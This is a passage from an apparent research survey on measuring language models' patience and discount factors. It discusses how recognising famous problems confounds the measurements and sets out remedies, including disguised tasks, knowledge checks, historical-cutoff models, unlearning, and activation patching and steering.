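| Famous problem | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.25 |
| Obscure problem | 0.55 | 0.65 | +0.10 |

The job wording raises δ by 0.10 even when there is no famous problem to recognise. This part could come from norms about work, from the difference between death and market collapse, or from better comprehension. If the wording has the same effect on the famous problem, it accounts for 0.10 of the 0.25 there, which leaves 0.15 for recognition:

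(0.80 − 0.55) − (0.65 − 0.55) = 0.15

Economists call this a difference in differences. It assumes that, without recognition, changing the wording from asset to job would have moved δ by the same amount in both problems. No result in the table can confirm this. If the obscure problem let the worker go back to an offer they had refused, for example, the fear of remaining unemployed would matter less, so the job wording might have a smaller effect for a reason unrelated to recognition. The calculation would wrongly count that difference as a knowledge effect. Changing the pattern of offers is safer because it has no obvious connection with jobs or assets.

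The design also assumes that the model recognises the famous problem only in the job wording and never recognises the obscure one. If it recognised the famous problem in all the job prompts but also in 40% of the asset prompts, the disguise would have removed only 60% of the recognition. The full effect of recognition would then be 0.15/0.6, or 0.25, provided it was the same in every prompt.

Estimating a difference between four averages takes a lot of data. With 100 usable experiments in each of the four versions and a standard deviation of 0.25, which is typical of the job-search estimates, the standard error of the result is 0.05. That is small enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.15, but not one of 0.05.

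A model can still draw on what it has learned when a problem is obscure. Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that models retrieve the solutions to famous games from their training text, and predicts that their choices in new games will still follow patterns from that text. Teo has not tested this prediction. If it is right, an obscure problem shows how a model chooses without a ready-made solution, but those choices could still reflect general lessons about money and waiting.

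Bose's (2026) study of psychological experiments, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, has already used a crossed design. Bose gave models Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which people hear several others give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. About a third of human participants go along with the group. Bose either named the Asch experiment in the prompt or described an ordinary group task. In each case, the models compared either lines, as in the original test, or invented strings of symbols.

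| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | Experiment unnamed | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Classic lines | 0% conformed | 83% conformed |
| Invented symbols | 0% conformed | 39% conformed |

Naming the experiment had a large effect even when the content was invented, and a larger effect with the classic lines. In some responses the model gave the correct answer, then changed it to agree with the group. Two Llama models hardly conformed in any of the four versions, so a knowledge effect found in one model may not appear in another.

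Bose warns that the effect of a label does not prove that the model recognised the experiment. A prompt that mentions conformity may work as a hint to conform, even for a model that knows nothing about Asch. Bose could check this by putting the wrong experiment's name on the task, but has not yet done so. A researcher who added McCall's name to the job search task would have the same problem if the label also mentioned patience. Bose also notes that nobody can verify that invented material is absent from a model's training data.

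### Several disguises and a check on each

A researcher who recasts the prompt only once can't separate the effect of the model no longer recognising the problem from the effect of the new story. Several recast prompts show how much δ varies between stories when the model recognises none of them. If ten disguised versions gave values between 0.25 and 0.60, for example, a δ of 0.82 in the job story would be unusual, while a δ of 0.50 would be well within the range. Two disguises are too few to establish such a range, and for Phi 4 the two gave values 0.34 apart.

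The model's answers could depend on details of the story rather than on whether it recognises the problem, so the disguises should vary in those details. They could involve a person or a company and end in death or the expiry of a contract, and a few could be about things other than money. All of them should specify how often offers arrive and what future offers will be like. The researcher should replace any term, such as "reserve price", whose existing meaning suggests an answer.

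The researcher also has to measure how often the model recognises each version, for example by asking it in a separate conversation whether the problem resembles one it knows. If recognition explains the results, δ should differ most between the versions the model often recognises and those it rarely recognises. If δ varies just as much among the versions it never recognises, the stories are the more likely cause.

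### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, give nearly the opposite advice. They recommend telling the model how the experiment works, because a model shown only one version of a question at a time may assume different background details for each version.

They demonstrated this by asking GPT-4o mini to act as a customer looking at one of 40 grocery products and varying the price from zero to twice its usual level. When the price was higher, the model's answers also implied that the customer had paid more last time and that competing products cost more. In an experiment with people, changing a product's price would not change what they had paid before.

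The effect on simulated sales was large. The model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell, whereas in a similar survey of about 1,000 Americans, fewer people wanted to buy as the price rose. Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity in the question. A price of $6 could be one a researcher set at random, or one a customer finds in a shop where everything is expensive. The model has learned mostly from situations of the second kind.

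Adding more detail to the prompt can cause a different problem. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing drink in the prompt, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than its rival. Real customers often don't compare prices so strictly, so mentioning the competing price had led the simulated customers to give it too much weight.

Gui and Toubia therefore told the models that the price was random, gave its range, and explained that the customer saw only one price and did not know about the experiment. This reduced the error in predicting people's choices for every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, so its predictions were still poor. The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, so some of the gain may have come from the new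 role.

Their argument also applies to tests of patience. A model that reads about a larger future payment may assume a different kind of payer, with a different risk of default. Recasting the prompt makes this problem worse because it changes almost all of the background at once. A typical job seeker may have little in savings, while someone who owns a financial asset probably has more. If a model chooses as each of these people would, its δ could differ between the stories even if it recognised neither story.

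*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes detecting such shifts by asking the simulated person about traits that the experiment could not have changed, such as race. If the answers differ between two versions of an experiment, the model is probably simulating different people. In the job search, a researcher could ask about the decision-maker's age, savings and other income after each choice. If the asset owner was older and richer, the prompts could give both characters the same age and savings. Lin and colleagues found that specifying traits closely related to the question reduced the bias, while specifying less relevant ones helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse.

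Full disclosure suits Gui and Toubia's purpose of predicting human buyers, because a model that knows more about how people respond to prices should predict them better. But if a researcher wants to know how patient a model is when it does not recognise the experiment, telling it that the prompt tests time preference would defeat the purpose. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a trade-off in which disclosure may make the comparison between conditions cleaner but change the psychological process the researcher wanted to study. The jump in conformity after Bose named the Asch experiment suggests that this change can be large.

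A researcher could add a sentence to the job prompt explaining that a computer drew today's wage at random from the stated distribution, so a low offer carries no information about the worker's skills or the state of the economy. This would disclose the random part of the design without mentioning McCall, patience or the expected result. The job and asset stories already include some of this information, because they describe the distribution of offers, while the seller's story describes only the past. Running every story with and without the extra sentence would show whether the disclosure changes δ.

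## Unfamiliar tasks, knowledge checks and models without the theory

McCall's job-search problem is still the same problem when it is given a different story, so a model that recognises it can still use his solution. To avoid this, a researcher can choose a task with no textbook solution, measure the model's knowledge of the test, or use a model trained without the theory. Most work so far uses unfamiliar tasks, usually to study how models would behave as assistants.

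### A refund for waiting

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) had six models accept or refuse offers for a user who has arrived at a prepaid appointment and can get part of the money back by waiting. The prompt explains that the user has no other commitments that day and can wait in a room with snacks and a bathroom. The refunds ranged from €0.10 to €1,000, and each model answered "yes" or "no" to every offer five times. The researchers took the refund that a model accepted half of the time as its price for the wait.

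No famous experiment gives a typical refund for an hour in a waiting room, so a model has no obvious answer to recall. The prices for 60 minutes varied widely:

| Model | Deciding for a user | User asks in the first person | Reasoning before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 | under €0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | €0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 | €1.51 |
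| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 | €3.23 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 | €0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 | €10.50 |

In the original wording, the highest price is 55 times the lowest. The ratio falls to about seven when the user asks for help in the first person. Much of the difference between models therefore depends on the original wording. Llama's price also changes with the language, from €0.96 in English to €6.14 in French and more than €1,000 in Chinese.

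Models sometimes turned down as much as €1,000 even when the wait was zero minutes, so waiting cannot explain those refusals. When the researchers asked why, the models often called the offer suspicious. Distrust of the payer also affects choices between dated payments, and an unfamiliar offer may increase that distrust.

These prices can't be converted into discount rates. If the appointment is worth €100 to a user who discounts at 20% a year, an hour's delay lowers that value by about a fifth of a cent. Almost all of the price must therefore be for the boredom or the lost hour, which economists call the value of time. A person could put a high value on an hour and still be very patient about money. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also took the EconEvals patience test, and Claude looked less patient there too, but two models are too few to show that the measures are related.

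### Whether the price of an hour follows wages

A model can apply a standard rule even to a task with no standard solution. Economists often value an hour by what the person could have earned in it, so a model that has learned this rule could base its price for an hour of a user's time on the user's likely wage.

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals et al., 2026) offered five models between $1 and $25 for a 60-minute delay and changed only the user's country, across all 193 UN member states. It then calculated how much of the variation between countries each of several indicators explained. The patience score in the last column comes from human studies.

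| Model | Average price, Africa | Average price, Europe | Explained by mean income | Explained by patience score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 26% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 82% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 84% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 39% | 16% |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 24% | 7% |

DeepSeek's and GLM's answers closely tracked income, although the prompt gave no wage. He et al. suggest that these models learned the link between time and earnings from texts on the subject. They could also have learned from ordinary writing that everything costs more in Europe. A researcher could separate these explanations by varying the user's wage and country independently, for example by describing a well-paid surgeon in a poor country.

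The weaker association with patience is hard to interpret. More patient people should need less compensation for a wait, but the share of variation explained does not show whether the models' prices were lower for more patient countries. If richer countries also have higher patience scores, income could account for much of the association. The $25 limit on offers probably explains part of why Claude's figures are low, since its price was $25 for most countries under one of the three wordings. Mistral's price was $25 for every country under that wording, but the researchers excluded those answers from its figures.

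Naming a country made no difference in Mazyaki and colleagues' 20-cent list. They tested different models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but we would expect it if one test measures the value of an hour and the other measures discounting.

When the prompt does state a wage, GPT-4o makes surprisingly little use of it. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, had it rank 13 ways of making the same car journey, which differed in cost, duration and whether there were trucks on the road. They fitted the rankings to

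U = b₁ × cost + b₂ × time + b₃ × trucks

and divided b₂ by b₁ to get the amount the model would pay to save an hour. On average this was $7.92, within the human range of $6.02 to $10.56. But when the traveller's wage rose from $15 to $50 an hour, the value of an hour rose only from $6.74 to $8.77. A model that always valued time at a fixed share of the wage would have more than tripled it. People's valuations also respond more strongly to income than GPT-4o's did.

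The agreement with the human range is less impressive than it looks, because the 13 options and their prices came from the 2001 study that supplied the human figures. The researchers also multiplied the costs to create more expensive menus. Their fitted equations give these values for a woman in her twenties with a degree, who earns $25 an hour and is travelling on business:

| Average price of saving an hour on the menu | Value of an hour to GPT-4o |
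|---|---|
| $6.60 | $8.00 |
| $9.70 | $10.90 |
| $19.40 | $20.10 |
| $29.10 | $27.50 |
| $38.80 | $34.10 |
| $48.50 | $43.00 |

GPT-4o's valuation of an hour roughly matched the price per hour on the menu it was shown, whereas a traveller with a fixed value of time would have given the same figure whatever the prices. Yan and colleagues note that people's valuations also rise with the prices on offer, and they count this as a similarity between the model and people. But it also means that the researcher's choice of prices largely determined the measured preference.

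One of Bose's experiments may explain why. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B a number to see whether its estimate of some quantity would move towards that number, an effect called anchoring. The number had no effect on estimates of real quantities that the model knew, but estimates of invented quantities were nearly identical to it. As Bose says, this may be sensible when the prompt contains no other information. But it is a problem for measuring preferences with tasks that remove what a model knows, because the model may then take its answer from the figures in the question. Researchers who use unfamiliar tasks should therefore vary the range of amounts and check that the estimated preference does not change.

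### Waiting one minute at a time

In the tests so far, the model makes one decision about the whole wait. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite decide again every simulated minute. It could eat a marshmallow for one point or wait 20 minutes for two points. A message announced each new minute, but the time did not actually pass.

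The model waited to the end in 75.9% of 19,200 runs, ate at the start in 12.5% and ate later in 11.6%. Waiting to the end rules out only extreme impatience. A chooser would prefer one point now to two points in 20 minutes only if its δ were below 0.966 per minute, which would make a dollar tomorrow practically worthless.

The runs in which the model waited and then ate are more informative, because no standard discount curve can explain them. Under exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting and present bias alike, anyone willing to wait 20 minutes for the larger reward should be even more willing to wait once only 15 minutes remain. Random slips could explain these runs. Among runs in which the model waited at the first decision, a chance of less than 1% of eating in each later minute would be enough to end about 13% early. Asking repeatedly shows how well a model sticks to a plan over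 many turns, which a single choice cannot show, but it also makes small errors look like impatience.

The personas had much larger effects. The odds of eating in a given minute were 66 times as high for a child as for an adult, and roughly 30 times as high for a persona that craved sweets as for one that was neutral about them. When Manakina and colleagues removed the age and the craving, nearly every run lasted to the end, which suggests that the impatience came mostly from the assigned personas.

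This version used the same reward as the original marshmallow experiment with children, one of the best-known studies in psychology. A model's choices could therefore reflect memorised information that young children often give in and that waiting is the admirable choice. The minute-by-minute format would work just as well with an unfamiliar reward, such as a file that becomes more complete the longer a program lets it download.

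### Tasks whose results nobody has published

A familiar type of question is less of a problem if the human answers did not exist when the model was trained. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that varied in income, age at death and other details. The researchers collected the model's answers before anyone had published the human results, so the model could not have recalled them.

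GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Its valuations of a longer life and of hardship at work were within 50% of the human ones. This is good evidence that a model can reproduce some human trade-offs without having read the estimates. GPT-5.4 could still have drawn on older research about how people value their lives. Also, a choice between a longer life and a richer one does not measure a discount rate.

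The same approach would suit a study of patience. A researcher could run a new human experiment with unusual delays and rewards, and collect the models' answers before publishing the human data. A close match would show that the models can predict human patience in a new case, but the researcher would need another test to learn how the models themselves choose.

### Measuring what the model knows

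Researchers can measure what a model already knows instead of trying to avoid that knowledge. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, did this for four personality and values questionnaires. They asked 21 models to reconstruct questions from their numbers, fill in missing keywords, identify the trait each question measures, and choose answers that would produce a given score.

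GPT-5 filled in 79% of the missing keywords, compared with an average of 39%. When aiming for a particular score, it missed by 0.10 points on average, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73. Models matched questions to traits very well, but this need not be memory, since a question about being reserved is obviously about extraversion. The reconstructed questions were weaker evidence of recall because, on average, they were no more similar to the originals than a general description of the trait was. Han and colleagues did not examine whether models that knew a questionnaire better also scored differently on it.

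Four similar checks would work for patience:

| Check | Example | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the problem | Which known problem does this resemble? | A similar prompt with no famous source |
| Completing the wording | $80 today or $85 in how many days? | The same question with altered amounts |
| Stating the solution | What equation gives the reservation wage? | The equation for an obscure problem |
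| Reaching a target score | Answer so that k comes out at 0.016 | An invented scoring rule |

The comparisons matter because a model can score well by guessing or calculating rather than recalling the answer. A model is unlikely to guess Kirby's delay of 157 days, so a correct answer is strong evidence of recall. Correctly naming a problem is weaker evidence, since GPT-4 tended to call every game a prisoner's dilemma.

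The researcher then needs to relate these scores to measured patience. Comparing models with one another would be misleading, because models that remember more are usually better at other things too. It is safer to compare prompts within the same model and fit

δ = a + b × R

where R is the share of runs in which the model identifies the problem and a is different for each model. Suppose a model identifies McCall's problem in 10%, 50% and 90% of runs under three wordings, and its δ is 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. Then b is 0.25 and a is 0.575, so full recognition would raise δ from 0.575 to 0.825. The wordings also differ in their stories, so this calculation needs many of them, and stories that are easy to recognise should not all be about jobs.

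Researchers can also look for a recalled rule in models' reasoning traces. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) considers why newer models appear more neutral towards risk. One hypothesis is that they have become better at applying the simple rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value. If so, their traces should mention other considerations less often than those of older models. For patience, a researcher could count the traces that use a present-value formula and check whether low discount rates come mainly from those runs. This assumes that the trace reflects how the model reached its answer.

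### Changing the textbook numbers

A memorised answer should fit badly once the numbers in a task change, but some changes should make no difference to a consistent chooser. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the experimenter multiplies every penalty by the same factor. In theory, this leaves each player's best choice the same, so a model whose choice changes is responding to the size of the numbers.

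In the worked job-search example, multiplying every dollar amount by 1.37 gives a benefit of $82.20 and offers that average $137 with a standard deviation of $27.40. The correct threshold rises from $114 to about $156, and a model with a stable preference would keep the same δ. The multiplier should be modest, because people and models both tend to be more patient with larger sums, regardless of what they have memorised.

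Other changes should alter the answer. If the chance that everything ends on a given day rises from 5% to 10%, the threshold for a perfectly patient worker falls from $114 to about $106. A model that recalled a typical threshold would give the same answer in both cases. If the answer changes by the right amount, the model is probably calculating it, but it could be using McCall's theory to do so. The test can therefore detect shallow memorisation but cannot rule out use of the theory.

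New content has the same limitation. When Bose named the conformity experiment and also told the model to value group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B went along with the group in 46% of trials with the classic lines but 4% with invented symbols, as expected if it was recalling a particular experiment. Bose also tested framing, where people choose a safe option more often when the question describes gains than when it describes losses. With the experiment named, gpt-oss-120B showed a larger framing effect on an invented scenario than on the textbook one. It could not have been repeating the textbook figure, but it may have learned the general pattern. Similarly, a model could reproduce hyperbolic discounting with new amounts because it has learned that people are impatient about immediate rewards.

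### Adding an irrelevant passage

Researchers can also add irrelevant material to an otherwise unchanged problem. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one correct answer, and made a second version of each that included an irrelevant passage. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without one. The problems were not public, so the models could not have memorised them.

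The models answered 58.7% of the original problems correctly. The extra passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Accuracy fell about as much for models that reason by default as for models with no reasoning mode. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy but did not reduce the drop caused by the passage.

The loss was 17.6 points on the problems the models had rated easiest and 6.1 on those they had rated hardest. Some of this difference arises because the models had never solved many of the hardest problems, so their scores on those could not fall. Still, the difference is consistent with models matching a problem that looks routine to a familiar type and then following the wrong cue. The written reasoning usually still led to the answer given, so a reader who checked only for coherence would miss the error.

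The experiment does not prove that the models were matching patterns, because an irrelevant passage can also distract someone who understands the problem. The kind of mistake a model makes would be better evidence. Suppose a prompt states that the user wants decisions based on a rate of 12% a year, as in the competency questions of Fish and colleagues, and includes a passage mentioning that savings accounts pay 4%. For a one-year delay, the correct switching point is $112.75. A model that switched at about $104 would have used the bank's rate despite the instruction. If it also switched near $104 when the prompt gave no preference, we could reasonably suspect that it relies on market rates.

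### Models trained on old text

The most direct way to exclude McCall is to train a model only on text from before 1970. Several groups have built language models with historical cutoffs, though for other purposes. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.2-billion-parameter model, on English texts from 1700 to 1913. Other models have cutoffs between 1875 and 1946. Another set has a separate model for each year from 2000 to 2024, but these are all too recent to exclude McCall.

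If its training data contains no text from after its cutoff, TypewriterLM cannot have learned McCall's solution, Paul Samuelson's 1937 formula for exponential discounting or the results of any modern experiment on patience. The data probably does cover compound interest, which is much older. The model might therefore show a low discount rate because it memorised a bank rate, but it could not have learned a hyperbolic curve from the literature on hyperbolic discounting.

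Keeping out later knowledge is difficult. Scanned books contain modern library stamps and catalogue notes, and instruction tuning usually relies on examples written by modern people or models. Luo and colleagues limited the answers in their training examples to words from the historical source passage and a short list of common words, but a modern model wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples. They also report that Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff, can name the US president of 1936.

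One test for such leaks measured the probability each model assigned to descriptions of historical events. Models with a historical cutoff assigned lower probabilities to later events, while a modern Llama model's probabilities varied little with the date of the event. A researcher studying patience could run the same check on sentences about job search and discounting.

The historical models are also much weaker. TypewriterLM answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a modern model about half its size. Some of the gap is due to the questions' modern language and subjects, but a model this weak might not produce usable thresholds in a job search. Even Mistral v0.3, a modern model similar in size to TypewriterLM, accepted almost every wage. The prompts would also need period prices, since $100 a day would have been an implausibly high wage in 1913.

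Also, no available modern model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Time Machine Experiments*. They had 240 people interact with either the historical model Talkie or GPT-5.5 to see whether this changed their view of the past. If Talkie looked less patient than GPT-5.5, the cause could be its size, its training or the habits of people before 1930.

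Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1913 would keep its size and training the same, but it would not remove what the model knows. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) warns that such instructions only partly prevent modern ideas from entering the answers.

Testing a historical model that simulated people of its time would also require human data for comparison. *The Yeoman's Portfolio* (2026) says there is practically no evidence on historical risk preferences. It estimates them from farmers' crop choices, including those of about 2,500 Kansas farmers between 1895 and 1930. Historical records of loans or savings might provide a similar benchmark for patience.

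### Before and after instruction training

Comparing a model before and after its developers train it to follow instructions measures the effect of that training rather than of knowing the theory. Both versions were trained on McCall's work, and most of their other knowledge is the same. The comparison could test the conjecture that human feedback makes models impatient. OLMo 2 is a suitable subject because the Allen Institute publishes it at several stages of training.

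The early version may not answer the question, because its developers have trained it only to continue text. Abdel Haq and colleagues left such models out of their study for this reason. A researcher could instead compare the probabilities that each version gives to the two option labels, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* does. Even then, patience may differ between the versions because instruction training has made the model better at recognising a problem or applying a formula, so that it uses its knowledge more.

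The closest existing work is on risk. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) trained models on pairs of personas and risk attitudes and found that the models' choices became closer to human ones. It lists time discounting among the preferences it did not explore.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget a chosen subject while keeping its other abilities. Unlike a historical cutoff, unlearning job-search theory would leave the model's size and most of its other knowledge unchanged.

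Unlearning can fail because the model stops naming McCall but still uses his solution, or because it loses related skills, such as valuing future payments. The researcher should repeat the knowledge checks afterwards and test whether the model can still value payments at a stated interest rate. They should also make a second copy of the model unlearn something unrelated, such as auction theory, to measure how much unlearning itself changes the answers.

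Suppose δ falls from 0.80 to 0.60 in the copy trained to forget job-search theory, and from 0.80 to 0.75 in the copy trained to forget auctions. The effect of job-search theory would then be 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. If a few sentences about McCall quickly restore both the solution and the original δ, the training probably hid the knowledge without removing it.

### Teaching the theory to a model that lacks it

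No published study appears to have measured patience in a historical model or in a model after unlearning. The cleanest experiment may be to add the theory to a historical model, because this requires no modern model for comparison. A researcher could make three copies of one historical model and train the first on texts about present value and job search, the second on texts about experiments in which people chose impatiently, and the third on the same amount of unrelated economics. Every text would use the language and prices of the model's period, so that the copies differed only in what they had learned.

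All three copies would then choose between $100 now and a larger sum in a year. The test would also include questions with a stated interest rate, and the researcher would discard any copy that could not answer them. In a hypothetical result, the control copy switches to the later sum at $125, the copy trained on the theory at $106 and the copy trained on findings about people at $150. Their discount factors (δ) are 0.80, 0.94 and 0.67, so training on the theory raised δ by 0.14 and training on the human findings lowered it by 0.13.

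If all three copies switched at the same amount, that would mean the added texts had no effect on this choice. The knowledge checks would show whether the copies had learned those texts. The control copy's answer would still reflect old books on thrift and interest. A small model of this kind might also use its training text differently from a leading model. To find out, a developer could train two modern models on the same data, except that one set would leave out the research on discounting and job search.

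## Looking for patience and recognition inside the model

Disguising a problem changes both its story and the chance that a model recognises it. With access to the model's internal calculations, a researcher could keep the prompt the same and change only whether the model recognises the problem. Several studies already use this access to measure or change time preferences, and the same tools might work on recognition.

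### Reading the strength of a preference

The scores that a model gives to possible next fragments of text are called logits. If the prompt allows only A or B as an answer, the gap between those two logits shows which option the model favours and by how much. Software turns the logits u into probabilities with the softmax formula, in which τ is the temperature and the sum covers the whole vocabulary:

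P(i) = e^(u_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(u_j/τ)

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster show that this is exactly a random-utility model, in which each option has the utility

U_i = u_i + τ × ε_i

Here ε_i is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. A chooser who always takes the option with the highest U picks each option with the softmax probability. Goli and Singh fitted a formula of the same form to GPT-4's choices, with the logarithm of present value in place of u and their noise parameter μ in place of τ. They had to estimate the discount rate and the noise from the model's answers, but with an open-weight model the researcher sets τ and can read u directly.

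Suppose the logit is 14.0 for the label of $100 now and 15.2 for the label of $110 in a year. If we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, the probability of waiting is

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(15.2 − 14.0)/τ))

With a gap of 1.2, the model chooses to wait 77% of the time at a temperature of 1, 92% at 0.5, and always near zero. The gap itself doesn't change with temperature. If the gap is −0.3 when the later payment is $105 and +0.3 when it is $107, the model is indifferent at about $106, so its discount rate is 6%. The EconEvals patience test needed 20 answers for each amount, whereas measuring the gap takes one reading for each order of the options.

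The gap also shows differences that sampled answers can hide. At a temperature near zero, two models might both choose the $110 every time, even if the gap is 0.1 in one and 5 in the other. A small change of wording could easily reverse the first model's choice.

Buchanan and Foster treat the logit as κV + ζ, where V is the option's utility, κ converts utility into logits, and ζ is a constant that cancels out when we compare options in the same prompt. To compare the strength of preferences between prompts, they must also assume that κ is the same in every prompt. If κ were twice as large in a job story as in an asset story, every gap between options' logits would be twice as large for the same underlying preference. The indifference point would not move, because the gap there is zero whatever the value of κ.

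These readings describe choices the model makes without written reasoning, which Buchanan and Foster compare to fast, intuitive judgement in people. If the model had room to write, it might calculate a present value first and show a different gap than when it can answer only with a letter.

A logit is also the end of a long calculation, so its value alone does not show what produced it. A gap of 1.2 in favour of waiting could come from a remembered bank rate, from research on patience or from stories in which waiting turns out well. The random-utility form cannot distinguish between these sources because it fits every word a model writes. It fits the logits for "Paris" and "Lyon" after "The capital of France is" equally well, and nobody would call the gap between them a preference. To find the cause, researchers have to look at earlier stages of the calculation.

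### Finding the layers behind a choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this with a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without written reasoning. The model has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. It represents each fragment of the prompt as a list of 2,560 numbers, called activations, and each layer updates the list by adding to those numbers. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier fragments, then a small network called an MLP processes each fragment separately.

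They first used probing, which means training a simple classifier to read a concept from the model's activations. They gave the model a question followed by either a short-term or a long-term answer, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" or "Culture-building and capability development". None of these answers mentioned time. The probe distinguished the two kinds with 99.2% accuracy at layer 26. It was still more than 95% accurate on new answers that did mention time, such as shipping products this quarter or developing technologies for 20 years from now.

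The probe classified answers that the researchers had supplied, not the model's own choices. A model with no preference between the two kinds of answer could produce the same result if it represented the difference in meaning. Accuracy was already about 80% at layer 0, so differences in vocabulary probably accounted for much of it.

Activation patching tests whether a component affects the choice. The researchers run the model on two prompts that lead to different answers, copy one component's output from the first run into the second, and measure how far the second answer moves. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the later payment are +2 when the prompt sets a ten-year horizon and −2 when it sets an eight-month one. If copying a component from the ten-year run raises the −2 to −0.8, the component has recovered 1.2 of the 4-point difference, or 30%. Copying from the eight-month run into the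 ten-year run measures how much of the ten-year answer the component can disrupt.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched 71 pairs of prompts about investments. Attention in layer 24 had the largest effect, and disrupting it alone removed about 56% of the difference on average. Restoring it alone recovered much less, so the choice also depends on other components. The next largest effects came from attention in layer 21 and the MLPs in layers 31 and 35.

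Patching every component separately takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also used attribution, which estimates the effects of all components at once from the slope of the output with respect to each one. Attribution again pointed to attention around layer 24, although no single unit accounted for as much as 1% of the total effect.

Probing, attribution and patching all pointed to layers 17 to 35. This agreement is not very precise, because the range covers more than half of the network, including its final layer, and the answer has to be determined somewhere before the end. Attention in layer 24 appeared repeatedly, which is more informative. But it also had the largest effect in a task that involved no preference, where the model had to classify a goal, such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef, as short-term or long-term. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave open whether layer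 24 represents time or simply helps to produce a decision of any kind.

Most of the patching evidence also concerns deadlines rather than patience. In 57 of the 71 pairs, both prompts included an instruction to choose the option with the greatest benefit for a stated time horizon. The answer therefore depends on whether the model follows an instruction, which it often failed to do in the deadline test. Only ten pairs left the horizon unspecified in both prompts, as a test of patience would. In those pairs, the MLPs had little effect, and attention in layers 21 and 22 mattered most.

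The activations also show roughly when the model settles on an answer. At the token that ends the user's turn, they were already sorted by the prompt's time horizon, from seconds to centuries, but the activations for prompts that would lead to different choices still overlapped. These separated over the next three tokens, which only mark the start of the model's turn.

### Steering towards later rewards

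Rios-Sialer and colleagues then turned the probe's direction at layer 26 into a steering vector v and added it to the activations h while the model was running:

h′ = h + α × v

A positive α pushes the model towards long-term answers and a negative α towards short-term ones. The researchers scored each setting by the average log-odds of a long-term answer against a short-term one. The score was 0.17 without steering. Adding the vector at layer 22 with an α of 50 raised it to 1.39, which multiplies the odds by about 3.4. For a choice with the average score, that would raise the probability of the long-term answer from 54% to 80%.

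The vector worked best at layers 19 to 22, although the probe was most accurate at layer 26. With an α of 20, steering at layer 22 raised the score more than twice as much as steering at layer 26. By layer 26 the model has probably computed most of its answer, so the concept is easy to read but has less influence on what follows. Researchers therefore cannot choose where to intervene by finding the most accurate probe.

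Steering also changed the model's longer answers. When asked how a team should handle a major challenge, it wrote more about resilience under positive steering and more about deadlines under negative steering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how long-term the answers were, but nobody compared its ratings with human ratings. In pilot runs with an α of 60 or −60, the text became incoherent.

The increase in odds is weaker evidence of patience than of planning style. The vector came from contrasts such as firefighting versus culture-building, which also differ in ambition and managerial tone. Rios-Sialer and colleagues accept that it may capture such features and call their steering evidence suggestive. They did not calculate a discount rate for the steered model. A researcher could do that by steering the model while it chooses between $100 now and larger sums in a year, and checking whether the indifference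 point falls.

They tried steering only on this small model, but repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In each, attention had its largest effect 60% to 70% of the way through the network. At that peak, a single attention component recovered about 90% of the difference in the smallest models but only 20% to 30% in those with at least 4 billion parameters. The figures for the smallest models are unreliable because those models may hardly have distinguished between the two prompts. If the trend is real, larger models spread the choice over more components, which would make it harder to control from one place.

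### Steering the job search

Cook and colleagues tried to steer the job-search decisions from which they had estimated δ. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed by only a few words, recorded the model's activations, and used the difference between each pair's activations as a steering vector, which they call a control vector. One set of pairs contrasted patience with impatience. Another contrasted high and low risk tolerance, because everything can end on any day of the search, and a model might reject a wage out of risk tolerance rather than patience.

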